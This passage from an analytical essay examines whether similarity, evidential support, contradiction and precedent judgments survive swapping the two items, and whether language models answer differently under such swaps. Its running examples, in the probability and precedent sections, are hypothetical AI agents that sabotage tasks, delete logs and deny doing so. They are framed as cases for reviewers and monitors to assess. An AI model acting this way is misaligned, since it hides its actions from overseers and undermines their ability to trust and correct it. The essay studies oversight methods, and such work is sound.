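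Oddly, people who received one version of the list gave ratings about 1.3 points higher than people who received the other, whichever country came first. Klein and colleagues call this a procedural effect. The shift was more than twenty times as large as the effect of putting the prominent country second, which raised the average rating by 0.06 points in one version and lowered it by 0.05 in the other. An overall shift cancels out of each person's asymmetry score, so it shouldn't have hidden an asymmetry.

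### How the sentence creates a direction

Tversky's participants clearly preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse, which is puzzling if ratings barely depend on direction. To explain this preference, Lila Gleitman and three colleagues argued in *Similar, and similar concepts* (1996) that "similar" is a symmetric word and that the direction comes from the sentence around it.

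The idea is clearest with location. "The bicycle is next to the building" sounds normal and "the building is next to the bicycle" sounds strange, even though each implies the other. Linguists call the first item the figure and the second the ground, which is the reference point the speaker uses to locate the figure. Gleitman and Partee (2020), in *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates*, recount people's answers to the question of when they would say that a garage is next to a bicycle. One person imagined a giant statue of a bicycle with a little garage on wheels going round it. Another imagined parking the bicycle and returning to find that somebody had built a garage beside it. Both had invented a situation in which the bicycle could serve as the reference point.

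The 1996 experiments tested this with nonsense words. People read "The zup is similar to the rif" and judged which of the two was more important, more famous and so on. On a scale where −1 means the zup and +1 means the rif, the average ratings were +0.45 for importance, +0.41 for age, +0.38 for both fame and size, and +0.15 for being immobile. Since the words have no meaning, the differences people saw between the zup and the rif must have come from the words' positions in the sentence.

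Young children draw similar conclusions. Chestnut and Markman (2014), in *Children's inferences based on figure and ground thematic roles*, showed children pictures of pairs such as a zebra and a horse while an alien puppet said things like "A blicket is like a toma". Five- and six-year-olds matched the first word to the less typical item 61% of the time and four-year-olds 58%, where guessing would give 50%. For sentences about location, the equivalent figures were 68% and 71%.

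*Similar, and similar concepts* also reports the same apparent asymmetry for 20 words that people think of as symmetric, including "equal" and "identical". This looks hard to explain with the contrast model, in which an asymmetry requires unshared features, because identical things have none. But people often call things equal in one respect when they differ in others. "The least of the citizens is equal to the president" flatters the citizen, and the reverse diminishes the president, but the two have many unshared features in either case.

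Gleitman and Partee conclude that the asymmetry in Tversky's findings was "an illusion". The results with nonsense words show that readers infer prominence from position, but not that position explains the whole difference in ratings of real countries. Tversky also expected the asymmetry to disappear when a question had no direction, so such questions can't distinguish between the two accounts.

The sentence account fits the Many Labs 2 result better than the feature-weighting account does. On the sentence account, similarity is symmetric and the wording only hints at which item is the standard, so a rater who is asked for a number can ignore the hint. If people instead give more weight to the features of the sentence's subject when they judge similarity, that weight should affect the number.

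### Bias that belongs to single items

Robert Nosofsky (1991) explained asymmetries without relying on sentences. Suppose that people have to name letters on a blurry screen, and that E and F are equally easy to mistake for each other. Someone who likes answering "E" will still call an F an E more often than the reverse. In a standard model of such tasks, the chance of each answer is proportional to the similarity between that answer and the letter shown, multiplied by the person's bias towards the answer. If the similarity of E and F is 0.2 (where a letter's similarity to itself is 1) and the biases are 0.6 for E and 0.4 for F, then:

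- F mistaken for E: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1) = 23%
- E mistaken for F: (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1) = 12%

This is a response bias, since it concerns which answer a person tends to give. Nosofsky used the broader term "stimulus bias" for any tendency that belongs to a single item. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, sets out the general model that Nosofsky reviewed, in which the measured similarity of i to j is

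$$p(i,j)=F\,[\,s(i,j)+r(i)+c(j)\,]$$

where s is a symmetric similarity, r(i) is a bias for item i when it comes first in the comparison, c(j) is a bias for item j when it comes second, and F is any increasing function. If F leaves its input unchanged, the asymmetry score is

$$\Delta=[\,c(j)-r(j)\,]-[\,c(i)-r(i)\,]$$

so it depends on one number for each item and not on anything particular to the pair.

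Tversky's contrast model is a version of this. If features add, his formula can be rewritten as

$$S(a,b)=(\theta+\alpha+\beta)\,f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A)-\beta f(B)$$

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on a single item. Tversky regarded all three terms as parts of similarity, whereas in Nosofsky's approach the last two are biases added to a symmetric similarity. The two interpretations can produce the same ratings, so ratings alone aren't enough to choose between them.

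Both do make the testable prediction that asymmetries add up. Suppose the similarity of the disk clean-up transcript to the cover-up report is 2 points higher than the reverse, and the similarity of the report to a third case is 1 point higher than the reverse. Then the similarity of the transcript to the third case must be 3 points higher than the reverse. If it isn't, some of the asymmetry must come from how particular cases relate to each other. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky himself described some asymmetries that item biases can't capture.

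Item biases fit the Morse code data well. Johannesson kept similarity symmetric and gave each signal a single prominence value, which reduced the average error from 0.174, for a symmetric model without biases, to 0.053. Part of that improvement comes from having more adjustable numbers, which let a model fit the same data more closely. Johannesson also ran his own small study, in which six people rated 72 ordered pairs of countries, and tested how well the models predicted ratings he had held back. The models with biases matched or beat the one without them only when about 15 or fewer of the 72 ratings were held back.

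### What survives, and how the directional view can reply

People do prefer one order of phrasing. When Chestnut and Markman gave 31 adults 24 pairs of everyday words, at least 80% of them agreed on the order for each of 18 pairs. They preferred "a tangerine is like an orange" to "an orange is like a tangerine", for example. Only 8 of the 30 pairs in Aguilar and Medin's second experiment showed a reliable preference, probably because in many of them, such as onion and garlic, neither item is an obvious standard for comparison.

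Aguilar and Medin also found direct support for the focusing hypothesis. When people rated similarity and listed features, they listed more unshared features for the subject than for the referent, by an average of 57.1 to 51.1 per pair. This held for 23 of 29 pairs. (A related finding is harder to use. The study's results show that people usually preferred the item with more unshared features as the referent, but its discussion reports that they preferred it as the subject.)

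People do seem to think more about the subject's features, as Tversky proposed, but this doesn't change their ratings. Their focus on the subject also means they noticed the direction of the question, so inattention can't explain the missing asymmetry. Perhaps the shared features change too. Someone comparing North Korea with China may think of communism, which is especially typical of China, while someone comparing China with North Korea may think of hostility to the United States, and the two effects could offset each other. Aguilar and Medin raise this possibility but point out that fixing size as the feature to compare should then have brought the asymmetry back, and it didn't.

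A defender can also argue that ratings are an insensitive measure. Aguilar and Medin themselves suggest that other measures may deserve more attention. The strongest candidates are Tversky's letter and signal experiments, which didn't rely on sentences, so the sentence account can't explain why people were more likely to mistake an F for an expected E than an E for an expected F.

But a bias tied to the standard could produce the asymmetry. Participants may have been more inclined to answer "same" when the standard was an E, whatever letter appeared next to it. An experimenter could check this by pairing each standard, E and F, with a letter that neither contains, such as D. If participants still wrongly answered "same" more often when E was the standard, the bias would come from E itself rather than from how E and F compare.

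The Morse signals are even weaker evidence, because Tversky could only infer their subject. The letter and signal data show that asymmetries can arise without a directional sentence, but not that similarity ratings should be asymmetric. In the best evidence on ratings, the average effect is close to zero. An average Δ of +1 on a ten-point similarity scale would be several times larger than any average in these rating studies, and an experimenter who found one would do well to look for a cause in the procedure first.

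This does not imply that asymmetries in relevance should be small. The sentence account depends on "similar" being a symmetric word, and "relevant" fails the test that Gleitman's group used for such words. "The report and the transcript are similar" means that they are similar to each other, but "The report and the transcript are relevant" normally means that each bears on some third matter.

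## The view that logic decides which relations can be reversed

Even if "relevant" is not a symmetric word, it is unclear which relation it names. A past case can be relevant to a new one because it makes some claim about the new agent more likely, commits a reviewer to a verdict, or answers a reviewer's question. On the logical view, each of these relations has its own rules about whether the two cases can swap roles. These rules hold whatever any person or model judges, so an experiment can only show whether a judge follows them.

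### Whether evidence supports a claim

In probability theory, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E makes H more probable. With P(H) for the probability of H, and P(H|E) for its probability given E, this means that P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Support in this sense always runs both ways. To prove it, assume that neither H nor E has probability zero, and start from the definition

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\wedge E)}{P(E)}$$

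where P(H∧E) is the probability that both are true. Multiplying by P(E) shows that P(H|E) exceeds P(H) exactly when P(H∧E) exceeds P(H)P(E). This condition stays the same when H and E trade places, so it must also be the condition for H to support E:

$$P(H\mid E)>P(H)\iff P(H\wedge E)>P(H)\,P(E)\iff P(E\mid H)>P(E)$$

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 transcripts, of which 10 show sabotage, 50 show log deletion and 8 show both. For a transcript picked at random, learning that it shows deletion raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to 16% (8 out of 50). Learning that it shows sabotage raises the probability of deletion from 5% to 80% (8 out of 10). If sabotage and deletion were independent, the expected number of transcripts with both would be 1% of 50, or 0.5. The actual number is 16 times that, which is why each probability rises by a factor of 16.

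Molnar (2026), in *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support*, proves the same result in seven ways and explains why it has so many proofs. Once the totals of 10 and 50 are fixed, the overlap of 8 determines the rest of the table: 2 transcripts with sabotage alone, 42 with deletion alone and 948 with neither. The overlap therefore determines whether the association is positive, and the association cannot be positive in one direction only.

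The theorem compares the two directions from the same starting knowledge, so it doesn't conflict with the example of the cover-up report, which was relevant to the new transcript although the transcript was hardly relevant to the report. Someone reviewing the new transcript doesn't yet know whether the agent was hiding something, and the report may change their estimate. Someone reopening the old incident already knows that the agent lied, so that probability is near 1 and can barely rise. For a reader who knew neither outcome, if learning that the old agent hid its actions made it more likely that the new one did, then learning that the new one did would also have to make it more likely that the old one did.

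The theorem also covers only claims that are either true or false. Molnar warns that when both variables have three or more values, a single number no longer determines whether the relation holds in both directions. For example, if reviewers grade sabotage as none, minor or severe, and log deletion as none, partial or total, worse sabotage can consistently go with more deletion without the reverse being true.

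A judge may also take "E supports H" to mean that H is more likely than not given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes firmness, which is how probable the hypothesis ends up, from relevance, which is whether the evidence makes it more probable. On the judge's reading, deletion does not support sabotage, because finding deletion leaves sabotage at only 16%, but sabotage does support deletion, because finding sabotage leaves deletion at 80%.

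### How much it supports the claim

The symmetry concerns only whether there is support, not how much. Deletion raises the probability of sabotage by 15 percentage points, while sabotage raises the probability of deletion by 75. Philosophers have proposed many measures of the amount of support, and only some are symmetric.

| Measure of support | Deletion as evidence of sabotage | Sabotage as evidence of deletion |
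|---|---|---|
| Difference: P(H\|E) − P(H) | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Ratio: P(H\|E) / P(H) | 16 | 16 |
| Carnap's relevance measure: P(H∧E) − P(H)P(E) | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Likelihood ratio: P(E\|H) / P(E\|not H) | 18.9 | 76 |

Rudolf Carnap's measure shows where the asymmetry in the difference comes from. Call its value c. Then

$$P(H\mid E)-P(H)=\frac{c}{P(E)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(E\mid H)-P(E)=\frac{c}{P(H)}$$

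The two differences have the same numerator, so they differ only because one claim is more common than the other. Deletion is five times as common as sabotage, so the larger difference, 75, is five times the smaller, 15.

Prominence and probability can produce the same asymmetry, which complicates any test of the directional view. On Tversky's account, common items are more prominent, and similarity is higher when the more prominent item is the referent. On the difference measure, support is greater when the rare claim is the evidence and the common claim is the hypothesis. A judge who scores "sabotage is relevant to deletion" above "deletion is relevant to sabotage" might therefore be influenced by prominence or might be judging the probabilities correctly. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need pairs in which the more prominent item is also the rarer one.

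In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, Eells and Fitelson (2002) argue that a good measure of support should not be symmetric. If someone draws a card from a standard deck, learning that it is the seven of spades is conclusive evidence that it is black, but learning that it is black is only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades. The difference measure gives 1/2 for the first inference and 1/52 for the second. The ratio measure gives 2 for both, since each probability doubles, and Eells and Fitelson reject it for that reason. They also reject Carnap's measure.

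Carnap may have agreed. Eells and Fitelson read him as wanting his measure to represent how far two claims depend on each other, a purpose for which symmetry is a virtue. On their reading, he also seems to have thought that the difference measure fits intuitions about confirmation better. *Carnap's Relevance Measure as a Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (2017) examines the formula in a similar role, as a measure of how well claims cohere.

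The card argument rests on intuition, and someone who prefers the ratio could object that the intuition is about firmness, meaning how probable each claim has become. "Black" ends up certain and "seven of spades" ends up at about 4%, so people may be responding to that difference. The ratio has few defenders now, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some philosophers think that several of the other measures capture different and equally legitimate notions of support. That seems right for oversight, because a reviewer deciding whether to open an investigation cares about the rise from 1% to 16%, while a reviewer combining several independent clues would do better with likelihood ratios, which can be multiplied together.

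### Entailment runs one way and contradiction runs both

Statement A entails statement B if B must be true whenever A is. "The agent deleted all the logs" entails "the agent deleted some logs", but the reverse fails because the agent may have deleted only some of them. An entailment can always be reversed if both statements are also negated, which logicians call contraposition. For example, if the agent did not delete any logs, it did not delete all of them.

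Contradiction follows the opposite pattern. If "the agent deleted all the logs" rules out "Tuesday's log is intact", then an intact log for Tuesday rules out the deletion of all the logs. The order doesn't matter, because two statements contradict each other when they can't both be true. Language models sometimes get this wrong. But negating both statements can remove the contradiction. If the agent deleted Tuesday's log and kept a few others, then it didn't delete all the logs and Tuesday's log isn't intact, so both negations are true.

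Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, use this contrast to decide when degrees of support should be symmetric. They treat support as a weaker form of entailment and counter-support as a weaker form of contradiction, so support may differ between directions, but counter-support should not. For example, drawing a jack proves that the card is a face card, while drawing a face card is much weaker evidence for a jack. But drawing an ace rules out a face card as firmly as drawing a face card rules out an ace.

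Their measure, Z, expresses a change in probability as a share of the largest change possible:

$$Z=\frac{P(H\mid E)-P(H)}{1-P(H)}\ \text{ if E raises H},\qquad Z=\frac{P(H\mid E)-P(H)}{P(H)}\ \text{ if E lowers H}$$

For the jack, Z is 1 in one direction and 0.28 in the other. For the ace, it is −1 in both. In the archive of transcripts, Z is 0.15 for deletion as evidence of sabotage and 0.79 for sabotage as evidence of deletion. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000 transcripts the agent reports its own actions to the user unprompted, and that only one of those 200 shows sabotage. Self-reporting then lowers the probability of sabotage from 1% to 0.5%, and sabotage lowers the probability of self-reporting from 20% to 10%. Each halves the probability of the other, so Z is −0.5 in both directions, even though the drops are 0.5 and 10 percentage points.

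Crupi and colleagues answer the worry that these examples depend on certainty. They imagine two devices that are each correct 95% of the time. One reports whether a card is a jack, and the other reports whether it is a face card. Neither report strictly implies the other, but "jack" still seems to support "face card" more than "face card" supports "jack". They see no reason for the two directions to differ if the jack detector is replaced with an ace detector.

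They also compared Z with people's judgments. In an earlier experiment, 26 people watched ten balls being drawn from an urn that was either mostly black (30 black, 10 white) or mostly white (15 black, 25 white), and judged after each draw how much it supported each possibility. Z's average correlations with these judgments were 0.76 and 0.78 for the two urns, against 0.57 and 0.59 for the simple difference. But a measure based on likelihoods did almost as well, at 0.74 and 0.75, and on that measure counter-support is asymmetric. The experiment couldn't test the disputed point directly, because the draw was always the evidence and the urn always the hypothesis. Crupi and colleagues do cite a 1990 study by Daniel Osherson and others in which people did not generally find an argument as strong after its premise and conclusion were swapped.

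### When one case settles another

A precedent does more than make a claim probable. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) describes the doctrine of precedent as a kind of logic by which earlier decisions constrain later courts but leave them some freedom to respond to new circumstances.

The formal version starts from factors, which are facts that favour one side. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, an early computer program for arguing from past legal cases, used them, and the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) applies the approach to a dispute over trade secrets. The two precedents in that example, *Yokana* and *American Precision*, share two factors, and each has one that the other lacks. A similarity score might count those two differences equally, while a lawyer would ask which side each one helps.

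Horty's result model makes that question exact. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the definition. Let X be the factors in a past case, Y the factors in a new one, and s the outcome of the past case. Write X^s for the factors in X that favour s and X^o for those that oppose it. The past case requires outcome s in the new one if

$$X^{s}\subseteq Y^{s}\quad\text{and}\quad Y^{o}\subseteq X^{o}$$

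The new case must contain everything that favoured the outcome in the past case, and nothing against that outcome that the past case lacked. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that every difference between the cases then makes the new one at least as strong for the same outcome.

Suppose a reviewer once stopped an agent for deleting logs even though the user had given permission. In a new case, an agent with the same permission deletes logs and then denies deleting them.

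| | Favours stopping the agent | Opposes stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old case (agent stopped) | Deleted logs | User gave permission |
| New case | Deleted logs; denied it | User gave permission |

The old case settles the new one, because if deletion was enough to outweigh permission, deletion plus a denial must be enough too. Suppose the reviewer had instead seen the case with the denial first, and had stopped the agent because of both the deletion and the denial. That decision would not settle the case without a denial, because the denial may have been needed to outweigh the permission. In the result model, two cases with the same outcome settle each other only if their factors are identical, since each list has to contain the other.

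This asymmetry depends partly on which side each factor favours, whereas the asymmetry in Tversky's ratio model depends only on how much the cases overlap. All of the old case's factors appear in the new one, but only two of the new case's three appear in the old. If the denial were replaced with a fact on the other side, such as that the agent had made a full backup of the logs, the overlap would be the same, but the old case would no longer settle the new one. No formula that only counts shared and unshared features can distinguish these two situations, however it weights them.

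Whether the relation can be reversed can also depend on the reason given for the earlier decision. In Horty's other model, the reason model, a case consists of its facts, its outcome and the court's reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes that reason as the factors favouring the outcome that the judge considered sufficient, given everything on the other side. Suppose that the reviewer stops the agent in the case with the denial but cites only the deletion. The reviewer has then ruled that deletion alone outweighs permission, which settles the old case, where deletion and permission are the only factors. Each case therefore settles the other. If the reviewer cites the denial as well, the relation runs only one way. In the result model, which does not include the stated reason, the relation runs one way whichever grounds the reviewer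 cites. The result model is equivalent to a reason model in which every decision cites all the factors in its favour.

As Mullins points out, a decision that cites more factors constrains fewer later cases. In his example, an airline refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, and the court held that the risk to safety or hygiene outweighed the fact that the animal was caged or on a leash. A later passenger has a leashed dog that also poses a risk but is an assistance animal. A court can't find for this passenger just because of the leash, since the first court already ranked the leash below the risk. But it can distinguish the precedent, as lawyers call it, and find for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor the first court never weighed.

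Mullins mainly discusses a different practice, in which a later court narrows a precedent by treating as essential a fact that the first court didn't rely on. A later reviewer could do this to the decision that cited only deletion, by insisting that the denial must have mattered. Mullins shows that if such reinterpretation has no limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the first reviewer's stated reason no longer constrains anyone. He proposes treating the practice as a limited form of overruling. In a library of oversight cases, then, recorded reasons affect which cases settle which others only if later reviewers have to respect those reasons.

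Precedent in law also has a direction in time. Grant Lamond argues in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent is a special kind of reason, and that later courts must decide on the basis that the earlier decision was correct. This obligation comes from the institution, not from the lists of factors, and an archive of AI incidents has no equivalent unless whoever runs it says that past verdicts are binding. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* shows why this matters when past verdicts conflict. In its example, one case was decided for the plaintiff and another for the defendant, although the second had more in the plaintiff's favour and less in the defendant's. A third case can then fall under both precedents. The facts don't settle which precedent prevails, so someone has to say, perhaps choosing the newer one or the one from a higher court.

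### What has to survive a swap

In the table, "swap" means role reversal with the same two items and the same background knowledge.

| Relation | What must survive the swap | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The score, if similarity is symmetric; on Tversky's account, only if neither item is the subject | On Tversky's account, the score when one item is the subject |
| Duplication (same content) | The whole answer | Nothing |
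| Contradiction | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Entailment | Nothing, unless the swap also negates both statements | The whole answer |
| Evidential support | Whether one claim raises, lowers or doesn't affect the probability of the other; also the ratio | The size of the change in percentage points; which claim ends up probable |
| Precedent | Nothing in general; in the result model, the whole answer if the factors and outcomes are the same | Whether one case settles the other |
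| Answering a query | Nothing | The whole answer |

A judge who gives 8 out of 10 in both directions may therefore be right or wrong, depending on the relation. Contradiction requires equal scores. For precedent, equal scores would be suspicious unless the two cases had the same factors. For support, they could be right on the ratio measure and wrong on the difference measure.

One objection is that "relevant", in ordinary use, doesn't correspond to any single row of the table. Even specialists use it differently. Carnap treats relevance as a symmetric relation between claims, while in search it is a directed relation from a document to someone's need. A reviewer who calls the cover-up report relevant may mean that it raises a suspicion, suggests a check, points to a verdict, or does some combination of these. If the word doesn't specify the relation, logic can't show that any particular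 asymmetry score is a mistake.

Asking only whether one case is relevant to another leaves open which relation is meant, so logic can't determine whether the answer should stay the same when the cases are swapped. A more specific question can fix this. "Does the old case make it more likely that this agent was hiding something?" is about support, so the yes-or-no answer must stay the same after a swap if the background does. "Would the old decision require us to stop this agent?" is about precedent, so the answer can change. "What should I check in this transcript?" is a query that the report on the old case may answer. Three narrow questions take more work than one broad one and could miss a connection that nobody thought to ask about, so the broad question may still be useful for finding candidates. However, there is no correct value to compare its asymmetry score with.

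## Do language models answer differently when the two items are swapped?

Language models often change their answers when two texts in a prompt are swapped, but most of the clear cases come from the order of the texts rather than their roles in the comparison. A December 2026 search of preprints found only one direct test of whether models' similarity judgments depend on which item is compared to which. That test used models that are now more than two years old, and it found little more asymmetry than chance would produce.

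### The country ratings, recounted

That test was the country ratings by Uprety and colleagues, which used eight models, four temperatures and three wordings, for 96 settings in all. A setting counted as human-like if it met two criteria. First, the ratings had to be significantly higher when the less prominent country came first (one-sided test across the pairs, 5% level). Second, the difference had to disappear when a single prompt asked for both directions, on the reasoning that a person who saw both questions together would recognise similarity as symmetric and give the same number twice.

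The study's text reports nine settings that met both criteria, but its table lists eight. Neither number is strong evidence of a directional tendency. If no model had one, 96 tests at the 5% level would still produce about five significant results, and if the tests were independent, there would be about an 11% chance of eight or more. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.017, well above the threshold of about 0.0005 under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

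The table omits any setting that met the first criterion but failed the second, so the true number of significant differences could be higher. It does include every significant result for GPT-4 and both sizes of Llama 3, because they gave identical scores in every two-question prompt and so always met the second criterion. These three models produced three significant results in 36 settings, and chance alone would produce about two. GPT-4's one result appeared with one wording at one temperature and didn't recur at the other three. Llama 3 8B produced the other two results at neighbouring temperatures with the same wording. That looks a little more like a stable tendency, although two such similar settings are hardly independent evidence.

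Asking for both directions in one prompt made most differences disappear, but a model may copy its first score, which is in its input when it writes the second. Identical scores therefore don't show that direction had no effect on the separate ratings. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a 2026 study of probability judgments, also asks its questions both in separate chats and together in one chat, and treats agreement within one chat as the weaker test.

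People did the opposite in Aguilar and Medin's experiments, where an asymmetry appeared only when the same person rated both directions in succession. The human pattern behind the first criterion is also doubtful, since people in Many Labs 2 rated the pairs almost identically in both directions. Judged against that result, a model with no asymmetry would be more human-like than a model with one.

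### Relations that should survive a swap

Contradiction is a cleaner test than similarity because it has to hold in both directions. *Math Natural Language Inference* reports 49 failures in 495 judgments. The paper describes the 495 as five times 93 pairs, but that equals 465, so the failure rate is either 9.9% or 10.5%.

Random slips probably don't explain all of these failures. When the researchers asked models whether a sentence entails itself, the models got it wrong only 3 times in 2,312. But that is about the easiest question anyone could ask, and contradictions were harder. One of the models, Llama 3, called 35.5% of the neutral pairs contradictions, so some of its labels were presumably close calls that could have gone the other way on a second run. The researchers ran each test only once. The swap also changed which sentence came first as well as which one served as the premise,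 so the failures could come from role, order, noise or some mixture. (Human annotators aren't reliable here either. The paper notes that the people who labelled an earlier collection of sentence pairs did worse.)

A model can also pass a swap test for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave 18 small models pairs of statements such as "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", and asked whether the first entails or contradicts the second. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right on 99.67% of 9,374 swaps like this one, but it answered "entailment" to almost every pair in the test. It answered that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice", and it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

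Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, by contrast, got only 45.2% right on a sample that mixed swaps with chains such as "A is taller than B, and B is taller than C", and nearly all its errors were false contradictions. Neither model's score is much evidence about symmetry, because each reflects a preference for one label. A fair test needs some pairs where swapping should change the answer, such as "Alice is Bob's mother" and "Bob is Alice's mother". Tests of relevance judgments need such pairs too, because a judge that rates everything 8 out of 10 will have a perfect asymmetry score of zero.

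### What newer models have been asked

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 judge relevance or similarity differently when the two items are swapped. Research on relevance has concentrated on other questions. *TRUE* (2025) reviews work in which language models judge whether a document is relevant, grade its relevance, choose between two documents, or check which key facts a document contains. None of these tasks swaps the query and the document.

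Research on similarity has a comparable gap. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, the anchor. For "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but "rat" was closer in the internal representations of every model without instruction training. Because the anchor stays fixed, the test can't show whether "cat" is as close to "rat" as "rat" is to "cat".

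The nearest evidence on frontier models concerns probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for the probability of a claim, and then asked in separate chats for the pieces from which that probability can be calculated. For example, a model might have to judge a news source from its track record. The probability that its report is true should equal

$$P(\text{careful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{careful})+P(\text{careless})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{careless})$$

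GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from this calculation by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Although this test didn't swap the items, the symmetry of evidential support follows from the same rules of probability. A model this consistent should therefore seldom judge that deletion supports sabotage while sabotage counts against deletion, except when the support is weak.

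That inference is safer for some models and tasks than for others. On the hardest items, which described the evidence only in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had average gaps equivalent to about 16 and 19 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Incident reports and transcripts are also mostly words. Still, the failures of 2023 and 2024 models are a poor guide to current ones. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found across five model families that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently after receiving new evidence.

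### Facts learned in one direction

Asymmetry may arise because a model can learn a fact in one direction without learning its reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, each phrased in 30 ways. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they put the name first, it could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but the name from the description 0.0% of the time, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

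The researchers found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent from those same pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They suspect that few training documents mention the parent first. Prominence may therefore affect what a model remembers, since there are far more texts about Tom Cruise that mention his mother than texts about her.

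Most language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the sentence "A is B" therefore trains a model to produce B after A but doesn't directly train it to produce A after B. A perfect model of the text would capture both directions, because the probability of A and B together equals both P(A)P(B|A) and P(B)P(A|B). Ordinary training alone evidently doesn't produce such a model.

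Later work has shown that the curse depends on how a model learns. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models trained to predict the next word still scored close to 0% on reversed facts. Training models to fill in words hidden anywhere in the sentence raised accuracy to 86.4% for facts about fictional celebrities and 60.2% for comparisons between nonsense words. When the training never hid the first item, accuracy fell to zero. Even the successful models appeared to store the two directions as separate entries instead of deriving one from the other.

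Changing the training data can also help, according to *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026). The training data for large models presumably already includes many well-known facts in both directions. But in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem would persist even in a model trained on the whole internet, because so many facts are rarely mentioned.

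None of this gives much reason to expect asymmetry when both documents are in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt and asked for its reverse, GPT-3 models of four sizes scored 100%, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. A judge that receives the full cover-up report and transcript doesn't have to recall either.

The country prompts are different because they contained only names, so the model had to recall the politics, geography and history. It might recall facts about China more readily when given "North Korea" than facts about North Korea when given "China". However, both names appeared in every prompt, so the model could have recalled a fact from either one. The same issue would arise in oversight if a prompt referred to a famous incident by name, or if a company trained a monitor on its case library instead of putting the cases in the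 prompt.

### Reading order

Swapping the texts changes how a model processes them. In a standard language model, the internal representation of each word depends only on that word and those before it. If the report comes first, the model processes it without the transcript as context, then processes the transcript with the report as context. Chen and colleagues suggested something similar for people rating analogies. Models also tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a long input. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, treats this position bias as a separate failure from the reversal curse.

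Recent measurements of order effects vary by model and by the criterion being judged. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare pairs of chatbot responses containing advertising, then swapped the order of each pair. After the swap, 31.4% of judgments were inconsistent on average, and 24.36% for the most stable model. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders 72.3% to 76.0% of the time when it compared research ideas for significance and clarity. It was more consistent on novelty and feasibility.

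*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found much smaller effects by asking each question 33 times, with the options in one order for 21 runs and in the other for 12. The answer was the same in all 33 runs for 82.7% of question-model pairs, and being listed first gave an option an average advantage of 2.1 percentage points. One exception was gpt-5-mini, whose order effects reached 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions.

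Part of the variation comes from how hard the comparisons are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) shows that inconsistent verdicts are concentrated on closely matched pairs. If two answers are almost equally good, a slight preference for the first position is enough to change the winner.

The direction of the preference varies too. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), the model Jev favoured the second position in all three choice tasks, Clef showed almost no preference, and Perplexity's preference changed direction between tasks. An experimenter therefore can't measure the order effect once and subtract the same number for every model and task.

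The effect of order can also depend on content, which can make it look like an effect of prominence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked for moral judgments about scenarios involving different professions, and some versions mentioned the man first. Order had no detectable effect on people's judgments, but it strongly affected those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, by amounts that depended heavily on the profession. If a model reacts to order more strongly for some items than for others, simply swapping the items will show different "asymmetries" for different pairs, even if the items' roles don't affect its answers.

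Average accuracy can hide a model's sensitivity to order. In *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of regional features of Quebec French, three models chose option A between 82% and 92% of the time, whichever sentence was option A. Their accuracy barely changed when the researchers swapped the sentences, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The researchers could see the instability only by comparing each item with its own swapped version.

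### Habits of ordinary language

In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) suggest that models have trouble reversing statements because ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different from "a physical illness is the same as a mental illness". "Night and day" suggests a stark contrast, while "day and night" suggests something constant. A model trained on sentences like these would likely learn that order affects meaning.

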